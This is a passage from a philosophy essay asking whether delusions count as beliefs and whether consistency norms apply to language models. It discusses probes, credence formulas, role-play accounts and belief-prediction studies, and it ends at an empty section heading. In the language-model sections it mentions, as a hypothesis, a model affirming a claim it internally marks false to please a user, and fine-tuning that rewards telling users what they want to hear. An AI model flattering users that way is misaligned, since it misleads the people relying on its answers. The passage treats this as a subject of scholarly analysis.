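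Bayne and Pacherie have some support from research on how people use the word "belief". Porcher writes that Rose, Buckwalter and Turri reported five studies in 2014 in which ordinary people saw monothematic delusions as typical beliefs. Frequent assertion influenced them more than consistent behaviour of other kinds did. Since Schwitzgebel takes his stereotypes from everyday psychology, these results suggest that sincere assertion should count for more than philosophers usually allow. They do not show that patients have the other dispositions of believers.

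One of those other dispositions is the tendency to deny whatever conflicts with a claim, which Tumulty notes is part of the stereotype for believing any claim. A patient who calmly affirms both sides of a contradiction therefore departs from the stereotype, but he may match the rest of it well enough for us to call him a believer. Schwitzgebel's account doesn't predict which patients will do this. Moore (2023) explains in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes* that Schwitzgebel calls his account superficial because it identifies belief with a surface pattern rather than with whatever causes the pattern. Observing how a patient responds to a contradiction would complete our description of him, but it could not be evidence against the account.

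Noordhof thinks we can often explain more by looking for a cause. He discusses Schwitzgebel's example of Juliet, who says that people of all races are equally beautiful but responds more strongly to beauty in white people. If Juliet mixes with liberals and wants them to like her, perhaps she secretly believes that white people are more beautiful. If she has no such motive, perhaps she believes what she says and her feelings don't match. Both versions of Juliet would be in-between cases, but we would expect them to behave differently among strangers. Similarly, Noordhof would rather say that a patient believes his delusion and then find out what stops him from acting on it.

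### A hybrid of belief and imagining

In 2009 Egan proposed that delusions belong to a distinct kind of attitude between belief and imagining, which he called "bimagination". Delusions respond to evidence and affect the patient's other thoughts less than we would expect of typical beliefs, but more than we would expect of typical imaginings. Egan argued that a state can have some features of belief without having them all. It might arise as an imagining does but guide action as a belief does, or it might guide only some actions.

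Egan's claim is stronger than Schwitzgebel's. For Schwitzgebel, calling a patient an in-between case means only that he matches no stereotype well, but Egan thinks the patient has a particular mental representation that plays a mixed role. Wilkinson (2013), in *The Status of Delusion in the Light of Marcus's Revisionary Proposals*, observes that Egan assumes there are separate representations in the head. Ruth Barcan Marcus rejected that picture. She imagined a thirsty man and his dog running towards a mirage, and held that both believe there is something to drink there. For Marcus, believing is a relation to a possible state of affairs, and it consists largely in acting as if it obtained. Wilkinson concludes that some patients do not believe what they say, but not because they have the wrong kind of inner state.

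Bayne doubts that bimagination makes sense if belief is a matter of norms. He can roughly imagine a halfway norm of consistency, which would apply across more contexts than a single episode of imagining but, unlike the norm for belief, not across all contexts. However, he sees no halfway version of the norm of truth, because being false either is a failure for a state or is not.

If he is right, Egan has a problem with consistency too. If a bimagining answers to truth, then whenever it conflicts directly with one of the patient's beliefs, one of the two must be false, and so a failure. The patient would then have a reason to care about the conflict, just as he would if both were beliefs. If a bimagining does not answer to truth, it is hard to see why the patient should care. Egan could reply that he is describing what the state does, and that psychologists do not have to give every state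 a norm. That seems a fair reply if the aim is to explain patients' behaviour, but it leaves open whether anyone can accuse them of inconsistency.

Noordhof worries that Egan designed the attitude to fit delusions and says little about how it works elsewhere. He cites Amy Kind's example of a person whose partner has just died, and who hears a noise in the next room and thinks for a moment that it is her partner. We would say that the death has not sunk in, not that she half-imagines it. Porcher asks why we should not just treat delusion as an attitude of its own, and Capgras and Cotard delusion as two more.

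The proposal predicts that a patient who notices a contradiction will feel more pressure to resolve it than a novelist would and less than a believer would. Almost any response short of complete calm or an immediate change of mind would fit this prediction. Bayne's halfway norm suggests a more definite one, that a patient will keep his delusional story consistent but leave it in conflict with the rest of what he thinks. DS kept his story consistent when he said that the impostor had gone to China and later that he had come back. But we would expect the same pattern from a compartmentalised belief, so it would not show that he had a hybrid attitude.

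Currie later moved closer to Egan's view. In a 2006 paper that Porcher quotes, Currie and Jones suggested that "belief" and "imagining" might name only "vague clusterings" in a continuum of states.

### Acceptance

To accept a claim is to treat it as true for some purpose. A defence lawyer accepts that her client is innocent when she plans his case, even if she privately thinks he did it. Noordhof describes how Keith Frankish built a theory of delusion on this idea. Frankish distinguishes two levels of mind. The lower level contains credences and desires of various strengths, many of them unconscious. The upper level contains policies of using certain claims as premises when we reason about what to do. Frankish counts a policy as a full belief if it has no restrictions. The lawyer's policy covers only her work, so it is not a full belief.

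Some delusions may be restricted policies. A husband might reason from the premise that his wife is an impostor when he talks to his doctor, but not when he decides where to live, because he does not want to leave his home or lose touch with his family. He could then keep the premise alongside contrary beliefs as easily as the lawyer could.

But the lawyer knows why she does this. If somebody pointed out that she had called the client innocent in court and guilty over dinner, she could explain the difference. A patient offers no such explanation and insists that he means what he says. Frankish can reply that the patient adopted his policy for unconscious reasons. Noordhof finds this plausible for a stroke patient who denies that she is paralysed, since she has an obvious motive, but less plausible for someone who says he is dead. He adds that when a patient calls the police about his missing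 wife, it seems natural to suppose he thinks she is missing. On the acceptance account, the patient calls because he is unconsciously confident that acting on the premise that she is missing will turn out well.

Frankish's theory at least suggests a test. A policy should depend on what the person gains from it, so how much the patient relies on his delusion should vary with the consequences, even if the evidence stays the same. If he stopped reasoning from it as soon as it threatened his home, that would fit the theory but would not rule out belief, since people also avoid acting on beliefs when the consequences would be bad. Being willing to drop the premise without feeling that he had changed his mind would be a better sign that he was following a policy.

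Richard Dub's version depends less on motives. In 2017 he proposed that patients accept their delusions because of cognitive feelings, such as the feeling that a familiar person is unfamiliar. Like an alarm, such a feeling produces a "temporary simulated belief", which lets a person respond quickly without updating everything else they think. Dub explains phobias in a similar way, as when someone afraid of spiders runs from one she knows is harmless.

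This account predicts that pointing out a contradiction will have little effect while the feeling lasts, and that the delusion will weaken when the feeling does. But the doxastic view predicts much the same if patients base their beliefs on strange experiences. Noordhof also asks why the husband says that his wife is an impostor, and not merely that she feels unfamiliar. The obvious answer is that the feeling leads him to take the thought to be true, in which case he believes it. If delusions are a device for avoiding wider changes in what a person thinks, it is also hard to explain why some patients elaborate them.

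To improve the account, Noordhof suggests that some patients may see that perception and testimony count against the delusion, and so do not take it to be true, but cannot dismiss it because of the feeling. Such a patient would recognise the conflict and not be indifferent to it, but would be unable to get rid of one side, much as HS kept feeling that he could walk after accepting that he was paralysed.

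### Religious conviction as a separate attitude

Wilkinson notes that when Bortolotti compares delusions with ordinary irrational beliefs, her examples include religious beliefs. But some philosophers doubt that religious convictions are beliefs of the ordinary kind. Neil Van Leeuwen argued in *Religious credence is not factual belief* (2014) that many of them are a separate attitude, which he calls religious credence. (He does not mean a degree of confidence.)

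On Van Leeuwen's account, factual beliefs guide people's behavior in every setting and change in response to evidence. Religious credences guide behavior mainly in religious settings, can be freely elaborated, and are subject to special authorities such as priests or scriptures. A man might sincerely say in church that God will provide and still insure his house. Van Leeuwen would expect the man to keep both attitudes without much trouble even if someone pointed out the tension, and to rely on the factual one when he needed to predict what would happen.

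This would weaken Bortolotti's comparison, but it does not by itself give us an account of delusions. A patient with Capgras delusion usually has no community that shares his conviction and no authority to consult about it. He also states it as a plain fact about who is in the house. To see whether he has something like a religious credence, we could check whether the delusion stops influencing him outside certain settings, but that would not distinguish a separate attitude from a compartmentalised belief. Better evidence would come from seeing how people respond when the two claims are brought together, and religious people do not all respond as Van Leeuwen's account suggests. Many have worked hard to reconcile a good God with the existence of suffering, which they would have little reason to do if the conflict were harmless.

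### Beliefs that people do not hold for evidence

Dutta (2025), in *Delusions Are Beliefs (Just Not the Kind You Thought)*, defends the doxastic view by changing the account of belief. He starts from cases such as that of a patient who said CIA agents had surrounded the hospital and were waiting to kill him, but then went out to buy an ice cream.

Dutta argues that people do not always base their beliefs on evidence. In an example he borrows from Susanna Rinard, a man with a mysterious illness has a 25 per cent chance of survival, which would rise to 45 per cent if he believed he would live. The man has a practical reason to believe it, even though the evidence suggests he will die. Dutta thinks that emotional or practical factors also lead to delusions, but that delusions are contrary to the evidence and harmful. A patient who says he is the Pope may have begun by feeling that others did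 not recognise his importance. Since evidence did not produce the conviction, we should not expect evidence to remove it easily, especially as Dutta thinks delusions involve close to the greatest possible conviction.

To explain why patients act against their delusions, he divides beliefs into two compartments. Explicit beliefs are those that a person endorses and would defend in an argument. Implicit beliefs guide what he does without reflection. For the patient in the hospital, this gives four possibilities:

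| Explicit belief | Implicit belief | What we would expect | Dutta's description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents are waiting | Agents are waiting | He says so and stays inside | Delusion that guides action |
| Agents are waiting | No agents are waiting | He says so and goes out for ice cream | Double bookkeeping |
| No agents are waiting | Agents are waiting | He denies it but is nervous about going out | Early illness, or an ordinary mismatch |
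| No agents are waiting | No agents are waiting | He denies it and goes out calmly | Recovery or health |

People without delusions can have similar mismatches. For example, a professor might sincerely argue that women and men are equally intelligent but mark women's essays more harshly.

The model works best for conflicts between what a patient says and what he does. If a doctor asked the man why he went out if agents were waiting to kill him, we would expect him to keep defending his explicit belief. But Currie and Ravenscroft's argument is about conflicts among a person's attitudes, and a patient can express both sides of such a conflict in words. The woman who said that her husband was dead and also that he was in her hospital seems to have endorsed both claims. Both would be explicit beliefs on Dutta's definition, so the distinction between explicit and implicit beliefs does not explain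 how she could hold both.

Dutta also holds that explicit beliefs are more sensitive to evidence. This makes double bookkeeping puzzling, because the delusion is then an explicit belief, the kind that argument should be best able to change. He allows that the division is not strict and that people can defend beliefs they formed for emotional reasons. His appeal to near-maximal conviction does not fit the patients in the SlowMo trial, more than half of whom accepted that they might be mistaken.

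His account does suggest a test in therapy. He describes a woman whose therapist persuades her that spiders are not deadly, but who still screams when she sees one and loses her fear only after gradually getting used to them. By analogy, a patient who already ignores his delusion in practice should only need to change his explicit view, whereas a patient who acts on it should need practice as well as argument. If trials found this difference, it would support separate explicit and implicit states. It would not show that both were beliefs, because Currie could also say that the first patient already has the right belief about the hospital and is wrong only about his own mind.

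### Whether the dispute is about a word

These proposals often lead us to expect the same behaviour, which raises the question of what their defenders disagree about. Bayne asks this about Egan and Reimer. Reimer thinks delusions are unusual beliefs, as penguins are unusual birds. An opponent could say they are more like whales, which look like fish but are not. Both sides agree that delusions play a different role from typical beliefs, and disagree only about whether it is different enough to need another name. Bayne suspects that our ordinary concept of belief is not precise enough to settle this, and that the answer matters little if belief is only a matter of functional role.

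Porcher describes a test that Dub has proposed for disputes of this kind, in which we ban the troublesome word and see whether people can still disagree. Two cooks arguing about whether a cucumber is a fruit will have nothing left to argue about once they agree that it contains seeds and that nobody puts it in a fruit salad. Porcher thinks the debate about delusions looks much the same. He recommends that scientists study the processes that produce delusions and leave talk of belief to settings such as therapy and the courts, where people cannot avoid it.

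However, some of the disagreements remain despite the ban. Currie thinks a husband with Capgras delusion is mistaken about his own mind, while Currie's opponents think he is mistaken about his wife. The psychiatrist German Berrios held that delusions are speech acts with no real content, and that a patient who says "I am dead" cannot coherently discuss what this implies. That is a claim about what patients can do, and Esmé Weijun Wang is a counterexample. She concluded that she was in an afterlife and had been given it because she had not been compassionate enough, and she became kinder as a result, even to telemarketers. The charge is much more convincing against Egan and Reimer, who could agree on everything a patient does and still describe it in different words.

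Bayne answers that the choice of word matters if belief involves commitment. We can accuse someone of being wrong if he says "The building is on fire" as a warning, but not if he says it to test a microphone. In the same way, a patient is open to criticism for falsehood or inconsistency only if his delusion is a belief. Bayne means only that the criticism would be correct as a judgement of the patient's thinking, not that doctors should scold their patients, which could be cruel and would probably do no good.

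Bortolotti objects that treating belief as a sliding scale leaves unclear whether a patient acted intentionally, and ethical and policy decisions can depend on that. Schwitzgebel replies that in many cases of delusion this *should* be hard to say, and that a theory that made it easy would be misleading.

Bayne's answer suits Currie and Ravenscroft, since they wrote about an obligation and not only about how beliefs work. A husband with the delusion that his wife is an impostor is not obliged to be consistent just because his doctor finds it convenient to call the delusion a belief. He is obliged only if he has committed himself to that claim, and Bayne thinks that for some patients there may be no fact about whether they have.

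## Whether a consistency requirement applies to language models

Chatbots such as ChatGPT also produce claims, and philosophers disagree about whether anything in them is committed to the truth of those claims. A chatbot runs on a large language model, which takes some text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. Software picks one of the likelier tokens, adds it to the text and feeds the longer text back into the model, repeating this step until the answer is complete.

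Developers usually train a model in two phases. In pre-training, the model predicts the next token in a vast amount of text, and an algorithm adjusts its internal settings to make the right token more probable. In fine-tuning, people or other AI systems rate the model's answers, and the developers adjust the model to produce answers that get better ratings.

Language models often give inconsistent answers. Because the software picks tokens partly by chance, the same question can get "yes" one time and "no" the next, and a small change of wording can also change the answer. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, consider this instability potentially the most serious threat to the view that models have beliefs and desires. If a person answered both yes and no to the same question within a minute, we would think they were confused or dishonest. If a model did so, it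 is also possible that it believed neither answer.

### Looking for beliefs inside a model

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein 2024) is about what conditions a model's internal state must meet to count as a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein look inside the model because the usual ways of finding out what someone believes work badly for models. To learn whether a person thinks rain is more likely than snow, we can let him choose between a pound if it rains and a pound if it snows. But a model can't collect the pound, and might not care about money even if it could. Herrmann and Levinstein also thought that models did too little for anyone to infer their beliefs from their behaviour. That is less true now. Goldstein and Levinstein describe coding agents, models that break a large task into steps, write and test programs, and try something else when a test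 fails.

Researchers do have one advantage with models, which is that they can inspect and alter every number inside them. As a model processes a sentence, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can train a separate program, called a probe, to tell from the activations alone whether the sentence is true. If the probe succeeds, the model may have an internal way of marking sentences as true or false. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions for treating such a marking as a belief:

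| Condition | What it requires | What a failure would look like |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The markings are mostly right about plain facts that the model should have learned | Many sentences like "Penguins can fly" are marked true |
| Coherence | The markings are nearly consistent, survive rewording, and extend to combinations of sentences | "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" are both marked true |
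| Uniformity | The same method of reading the markings works for different subjects | The method works for cities but not for plants |
| Use | The model relies on the markings to produce its output | Researchers change the marking of "Umbrellas keep people dry" to false, and the model's advice about rain stays the same |

A state can meet each condition to a greater or lesser degree. People's beliefs are not perfectly coherent either, and Herrmann and Levinstein ask only that a model's markings be coherent enough for talk of belief to be useful, so a few contradictions would not disqualify the markings as beliefs. Their coherence condition is about how the markings in fact fit together, whereas Currie and Ravenscroft's condition was about what a believer is obliged to do. The coherence condition is closer to Davidson's view that a creature has beliefs only if most of them form a coherent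 system.

Coherence is also not enough for belief. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that many properties other than truth are coherent, such as being true in some other possible world. A probe that detected what is true in a carefully written fantasy novel would also label sentences consistently. To tell belief from consistent fiction, researchers have to rely on the other conditions, especially accuracy and use.

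A model can appear incoherent because the probe is flawed. In earlier work, Levinstein and Herrmann retested probes that had seemed to detect truth accurately. When they added sentences containing "not" to a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent. The probes had evidently learned to detect something that correlated with truth in the original sentences but not in the negated ones. The drop in accuracy does not show that the model had contradictory beliefs about these facts.

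Contradictory answers are even weaker evidence, because the coherence condition applies to how a model internally marks claims as true or false, not to its outputs. A model might mark a claim as false and still affirm it to please a user. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that some unstable answers could come from such a gap between what a model believes and what it says.

### How training might create the norm

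Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, turn to the question of obligation. A toaster is arational, meaning that no norms of rationality apply to it. Someone with contradictory beliefs is irrational, because the norms do apply to him and he fails to meet them. Hofweber and colleagues argue that some models are arational and that consistency norms apply to others:

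1. A state is a belief only if being false makes it defective.
2. Pre-training selects a model's internal states only for how well they help to predict text.
3. So a false state that helps to predict text is not defective, and a model that has only been through pre-training has no beliefs.
4. Fine-tuning can reward truthful answers, and the model's states can thereby acquire the purpose of being true.
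5. Inconsistent states cannot all be true. So if a model's states have this purpose, a consistency norm applies to them.

The first step separates belief from imagining, as Bayne's norm of truth does. Hofweber and colleagues also explain why consistency matters for people but not for a model that has had only pre-training. People learn from the world, which contains no contradictions, while the model learns from a huge collection of text that contains many. The model's only task is to reproduce the patterns in that text faithfully. Doing so would produce contradictions, so requiring consistency would interfere with the task.

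They think a state could also acquire truth as its purpose without fine-tuning. Developers could connect the model to a camera, so that its states respond to what is in front of it, or choose the training text *because* it is true. Text that merely happened to be true would not be enough.

The weak point is the claim that a state's purpose depends only on what training rewards. Herrmann and Levinstein observe, in reply to a different argument, that evolution rewarded our ancestors for reproducing, yet humans track the truth at least some of the time. Hofweber and colleagues can accept that a model might track the truth as a means of predicting text, but they would say that its states are still answerable only to prediction. By the same reasoning, human beliefs would be answerable only to reproduction, and there would be nothing wrong with a false belief that led someone to have more children.

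They could reply that a means can become a purpose, as filtering blood did for the kidney in Miyazono and Bortolotti's comparison. But if representing the world accurately started as a means to reproduction and became a purpose of human beliefs, it could also start as a means to predicting text and become a purpose of a model's states. A model might then have beliefs before any fine-tuning.

It is also uncertain whether fine-tuning rewards truth. Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge that the people who rate answers can reward only what they *believe* to be true. Herrmann and Levinstein describe fine-tuning as making models better at telling users what they want to hear. If half the raters held one view on a disputed question and half held the opposite, and the model learned to recognise each group and agree with it, training would reward the model for giving contradictory answers.

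The preface paradox shows a limitation of the final step. Littlejohn's woman with 100 letters aims at truth in each of her beliefs, and each is very likely to be true, but she knows that one of them is false. So even if beliefs are supposed to be true, it doesn't follow that a large set of them must be consistent. The step is more secure for a claim and its denial, because a model that believed both would certainly be wrong about one.

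Even if the argument works, researchers would have trouble recognising a violation of the norm. A fine-tuned model keeps much of what it learned in pre-training. If it affirms both a claim and its denial, it may be failing to be truthful or succeeding in reproducing inconsistent text. Hofweber and colleagues think people do not face a conflict of norms like this. They suggest training a new model from scratch on text whose consistency researchers control. If all the text were consistent, inconsistency in the text could not explain the model's contradictions.

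On this account, a model that showed no tendency to correct its contradictions could still be subject to the norm, and therefore irrational, if training had given its states the purpose of being true. On the repaired version of Currie and Ravenscroft's argument, the model would be exempt, because a norm applies to a state only if there is some tendency to keep it consistent with other beliefs.

### A model's credence

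Consistency can also apply to degrees of confidence, but a model's probabilities are about which token comes next, not about whether Lima is the capital of Peru. Hofweber and colleagues connect the two by asking the model "Is it the case that *p*?" They add up the probabilities of all the answers that assent, such as "yes" and "indeed", and call the total as(*p*). The total for answers that dissent is ds(*p*). The model's credence in *p* is then:

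cr(*p*) = as(*p*) ÷ (as(*p*) + ds(*p*))

The formula leaves out answers that do neither, such as a refusal to discuss the subject. Here is how it works with invented numbers:

| Question | Assent | Dissent | Other answers | Credence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it the case that Lima is the capital of Peru? | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.60 ÷ 0.80 = 0.75 |
| Is it the case that Lima is not the capital of Peru? | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.10 | 0.36 ÷ 0.90 = 0.40 |

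The two credences add up to 1.15, so they are inconsistent. If the formula had taken the model's credence in the denial from its "no" answers to the first question, the two credences would always add up to 1, as 0.60 ÷ 0.80 and 0.20 ÷ 0.80 do. Hofweber and colleagues deliberately avoid that method. They hold that a rational believer would dissent from a claim as strongly as it assented to the denial, but that a believer can fail to do so.

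To explain what is wrong with such a failure, they use an argument that the philosopher James Joyce published in 1998. It measures how far a set of credences is from the truth by counting a true claim as 1 and a false one as 0, squaring the distance between each credence and the right number, and adding up the results. A lower total is better. Lowering each of the invented credences by 0.075 makes them add up to 1, and also brings them closer to the truth whether or not Lima is the capital:

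| Credences in the claim and its denial | Total if Lima is the capital | Total if it is not |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 and 0.40 | 0.223 | 0.923 |
| 0.675 and 0.325 | 0.211 | 0.911 |

Joyce proved that for any credences that break the laws of probability, there are others that obey them and are closer to the truth in every possible case. So anyone who aims at the truth has a reason to avoid inconsistent credences. This version of the norm also avoids the preface paradox, because someone can be 99 per cent sure that each of 100 letters is correct, and certain that exactly one is mistaken, without breaking any law of probability. But the argument applies to a language model only if its states aim at truth. If they aim only at predicting text, being further from the truth than they could have been is not a fault in them.

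### Doubts about measuring confidence

Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, doubt that researchers can yet measure a model's credences, or be sure that it has any. They defend three claims:

- When researchers say how confident a model is, they generally mean it literally.
- It is plausible that models have credences, but the evidence is inconclusive.
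- Even if models have credences, the methods that researchers use to measure them may not work.

Researchers say that models are confident about who directed the film *Fight Club*, so their talk of a model's confidence is not just shorthand for its next-token probabilities. Many of them also want models to be honest, not just to produce useful figures, and they distinguish a model that reports its own confidence from one that imitates a person whose confidence is well judged.

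The best argument that language models have credences is that credences would explain what the models can do. For instance, a model can find its way around a simulated place by giving commands such as "move left", and then describe the place. It may have degrees of confidence about what is where, or it may rely on statistical patterns in language instead. Probes can often distinguish true sentences from false ones, but Keeling and Street note that this too has other explanations. If a model had desires, and desired true things more strongly than false ones, a probe could identify true sentences by detecting those desires. Even if a model did have a state that resembled belief, that state might not come in degrees.

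Two of the three main ways researchers measure a model's confidence are to ask it for a percentage and to ask it a question many times and count the answers. With the first, chance partly determines which percentage the model gives. With the second, if a model names David Fincher as the director of *Fight Club* in 95 of 100 trials, researchers might conclude that it is about 95 per cent sure. But the count depends on temperature, a setting that the user can change without changing what the model has learned. Suppose that "yes" and "no" are the only possible answers, and that at the standard temperature of 1 a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.75. That probability rises to 0.90 at a temperature of 0.5 and falls to about 0.63 at a temperature of 2. Keeling and Street think that researchers could avoid this problem by keeping to the temperature that developers used in training, but they still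 see no positive reason to expect the count to match the model's confidence.

The remaining method uses next-token probabilities, and Keeling and Street consider the same ratio that Hofweber and colleagues propose. They object that it leaves out answers such as "probably" and "unlikely", which also express an attitude to the claim. If a model gives "yes" a probability of 70 per cent and "probably" a probability of 12 per cent, there is no obvious way to combine them into one credence. Hofweber and colleagues leave out such answers deliberately, so that they can ask whether a model that answers "I am certain" has a high credence. That is a good reason to separate a model's stated confidence from its credence, but it does not show that the ratio measures confidence.

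Keeling and Street also point out that "Did Fincher direct *Fight Club*?" and "Is it true that Fincher directed *Fight Club*?" can produce different probabilities. The invented credences about Lima came from two differently worded questions, so some of the excess over 1 might come from the wording rather than from inconsistent beliefs, especially since "no" is an ambiguous answer to a question with "not" in it. Sommer and Lombrozo found a similar problem with people, many of whom blamed their inconsistent answers on how they had interpreted the questions. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) suggests treating the answer to each prompt as a measurement of an underlying belief and checking how good a measurement it is.

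### Playing a character

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, deny that a chatbot literally believes anything. Before a conversation starts, developers give the model hidden text that introduces a helpful assistant, like the opening of a script. The model continues the script in the way its training text makes likely. Suppose its training ended before Argentina won the football World Cup in 2022, and it tells a user that France are the champions. Shanahan and colleagues would say that it is playing an honest, well-informed person living in 2018.

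Shanahan and colleagues illustrate the view with the game of twenty questions. A person picks an object and answers questions about it. A chatbot can play without picking one, by giving answers that fit its earlier ones. If the user asks it to reveal the object and then regenerates the reply, it may name a different object that fits equally well. Shanahan and colleagues think a chatbot treats its own character the same way, keeping many characters possible and narrowing them down as the conversation goes on.

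Bayne holds that imagining has to be consistent within an episode but not across episodes. If each conversation with a chatbot is an episode, a contradiction between two conversations is no more a fault than a contradiction between two novels. This would make the chatbot's claims more like pretence than belief.

But human pretence involves someone who has beliefs of their own. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) describes a game in which Roberta plays a queen and Callum plays along. Callum can explain what the queen does by what Roberta believes and wants, including her wish to keep the game going. On Shanahan and colleagues' view, a model playing a part has no beliefs or wishes of its own, and it is "role-play all the way down". On that view, Currie's account of delusion does not apply to models, because a patient who mistakes his imagining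 for a belief must have at least one real belief, about his own mind.

Fintan Mallory attributes the pretence to the user instead. According to *Chatbot apologies* (2025), he compares using a chatbot to a game of make-believe that helps people learn about the real world. Someone can talk about the hunter Orion to point out certain stars, without any interest in the hunter. Similarly, a user can pretend that a chatbot is telling her things because its output is a useful guide to the facts. If the chatbot contradicts itself, its output is a less reliable guide, but nobody has been irrational.

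Shanahan and colleagues limit their argument to models that have not been fine-tuned. They say it is unclear how fine-tuning affects the comparison with role-play, though they still find the comparison useful for fine-tuned models. Their argument therefore does not rule out the view of Hofweber and colleagues that fine-tuning is what can turn a model's states into beliefs.

A defender of the view that language models have beliefs can also point to information that a model's characters share. Noordhof distinguishes imagining from belief partly by the fact that imagining stops guiding behaviour outside the game. A model might play a teacher, a pirate and a swindler, and use the same stored information about France for all of them. Herrmann and Levinstein note that accurate beliefs would help a model to deceive as well as to inform. A state that guided the output whichever character the model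 played would not belong to any one game, so it would be a good candidate for a belief, even if much of what the characters said was pretence.

### One believer or many

Another reply to the role-play view is that the characters themselves have beliefs. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* quotes an interpretationist definition by Goldstein and Lederman, on which a system has certain beliefs and desires if we can predict its behaviour well enough by supposing that it has them and acts rationally. By this standard, a chatbot that played chess skilfully for a whole conversation could believe that its queen was in danger, whether or not some underlying agent was playing the character.

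Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that each conversation might then produce a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires. David Chalmers likewise argues in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* that people talk to something tied to a particular conversation. He calls it a "quasi-agent" with "quasi-beliefs", which leaves open whether these are real beliefs.

If each conversation is a separate believer, contradictory answers in two conversations are like a disagreement between two people, so a consistency norm would apply only within a conversation. In compartmentalised belief, by contrast, one person holds both conflicting beliefs and is at fault for the conflict. Treating conversations as separate believers would still not excuse a chatbot that affirmed and denied the same thing to the same user in consecutive replies. Excusing that would require counting each reply as a separate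 believer, which would explain no more than dividing one believer's mind into equally small compartments.

The proposal also helps with Helton's requirement that a believer be able to revise her beliefs. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that a model does respond to new information within a conversation, even though developers normally stop changing its internal settings before people use it. If a user tells it that the farmers' market has moved to Sunday, it can take this into account for the rest of the conversation, but it may give the next user the old day. They suggest that Helton's argument would allow the temporary states in a conversation to be beliefs, but not the information stored in the model's settings. The stored information would then be exempt from the norms of belief, even if it guided the model's behavior.

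Within a conversation, a user can point out that two of a chatbot's answers conflict and see whether it withdraws one. Ganapini would count a person's effort to restore coherence as a sign of belief if the person also felt some discomfort. The same behaviour is harder to interpret in a chatbot, because its training text is full of people who withdraw a claim when someone points out a contradiction, and a model playing a careful assistant would do the same. *Assertion and Belief* (2026) found that the models it tested treat a speaker as allowed to assert only what she believes, but a model could have learned this rule from text without being subject to it. Looking inside the model would give better evidence, by showing whether the state that guides its output across different roles changes when the answer does.

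## What consistency tests of language models have found

A chatbot that withdraws a claim may only be imitating a careful person, so one exchange tells us little about whether it has beliefs. Researchers have therefore put large numbers of questions to models, trained false claims into them, and examined their activations. Most of this work measures how well a model's answers agree with one another. Currie and Ravenscroft's argument is about what happens when attitudes conflict, and only some of the tests bear on that:

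| Test | Does it bear on noticing a conflict, or on revision? | What else could explain the result |
|---|---|---|
| Ask about the same matter in several ways | Neither | Agreement may be learned wording. Disagreement may come from separate stores of information, or from having no belief |
| Compare a model's answers with its activations | Neither | The researchers' probe may detect something other than truth |
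| Train in a new claim and check related answers | Revision, but only of the related answers | The training documents may already have covered them |
| Argue against an answer | Revision | A change may be deference, and a refusal may be a learned habit |
| Present a contradiction | Noticing, and also revision if the model changes something | The model may have learned how people talk about mistakes |

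### Predicting decisions from one belief

If a doctor thinks that a patient has a 15 per cent chance of kidney disease, we can predict many of the doctor's decisions about that patient. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Alex Smolin and Bryan Wilder ask whether we can also predict a language model's decisions from its beliefs. They tested nine models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra, on 500 cases in each of three areas. The models had to decide whether patients needed screening for kidney disease, identify the secret werewolf in a party game, and forecast the results of social science experiments.

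For each case, Smolin and Wilder asked 16 questions in separate prompts. Three asked how likely something was, and 13 asked for a decision. Twelve of the decisions were really four decisions, each presented in three ways. Someone who gave a patient a 15 per cent chance of kidney disease, and who followed the instructions exactly, would answer like this:

| Screen if the chance of disease is at least | Bet on disease: points won if right (1 lost if wrong) | Cost of missing a case, compared with needless screening | Answer |
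|---|---|---|---|
| 33.3% | 2 | 2 times | No |
| 20% | 4 | 4 times | No |
| 10% | 9 | 9 times | Yes |
| 5% | 19 | 19 times | Yes |

The bet in the third row, for example, is worth taking because the expected gain of 0.15 × 9 = 1.35 points is more than the expected loss of 0.85.

Smolin and Wilder treat the model's belief about each case as a hidden number *z* between 0 and 1. They assume that the model becomes more likely to answer "yes" as *z* rises:

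log-odds of "yes" = α + β × log-odds of *z*, where β is greater than 0

The log-odds of a probability *p* is the logarithm of *p* ÷ (1 − *p*). They estimated α and β for each decision from some of the cases. For each new case, they calculated *z* from the three answers about likelihood and used it to predict the 13 decisions. They then calculated *z* from the decisions and used it to predict the three answers. If a model's answers did not fit together, no single value of *z* could predict them.

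When one of the most capable models recommended screening one patient but not another, the predictions put the two patients in the right order roughly 80 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models. For the strongest models, they remained accurate when Smolin and Wilder fitted the formula to two of the areas and applied it to the third.

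A model's stated probability was a good measure by itself. For the best models, it had over 90 per cent of the predictive power of all the other answers combined. This is some reason to think that asking a model for a percentage measures its confidence, which Keeling and Street doubted. Smolin and Wilder tied the scale of *z* to the stated percentage, so the two match on average by design, but this did not guarantee that the percentage would predict decisions.

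Weaker models gave less useful percentages and were more affected by how the question was asked. They often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to make the equivalent decision without one. This isn't necessarily incoherent, since risk-averse people do the same.

Smolin and Wilder also tried describing each model with two hidden numbers instead of one, but this hardly improved their predictions. This is modest evidence against compartments, because a second number should have helped if a model used one store of information for bets and another for screening.

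But a model's estimate depended on its reasoning so far. For two of the models, Smolin and Wilder generated five passages of reasoning about each case and continued from each passage five times. About half the variation in the probabilities came from which passage the model continued from. So if we say that a model believes something about a patient, we may have to specify which conversation we mean.

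These results would satisfy many interpretationists, who attribute beliefs wherever doing so predicts behaviour well. But a simple risk calculator would also pass within its own area. It could turn a patient's age and blood pressure into a number and base every recommendation on that number, yet few people would say it believed anything. The language models did more, since they handled three unrelated subjects and followed instructions in ordinary English. However, each prompt contained all the facts of the case and asked for reasoning first, so the models could have worked out a fresh answer every time, with no lasting state to keep consistent. They also answered each question separately, so they had no opportunity to notice a conflict.

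### Repeated and related questions

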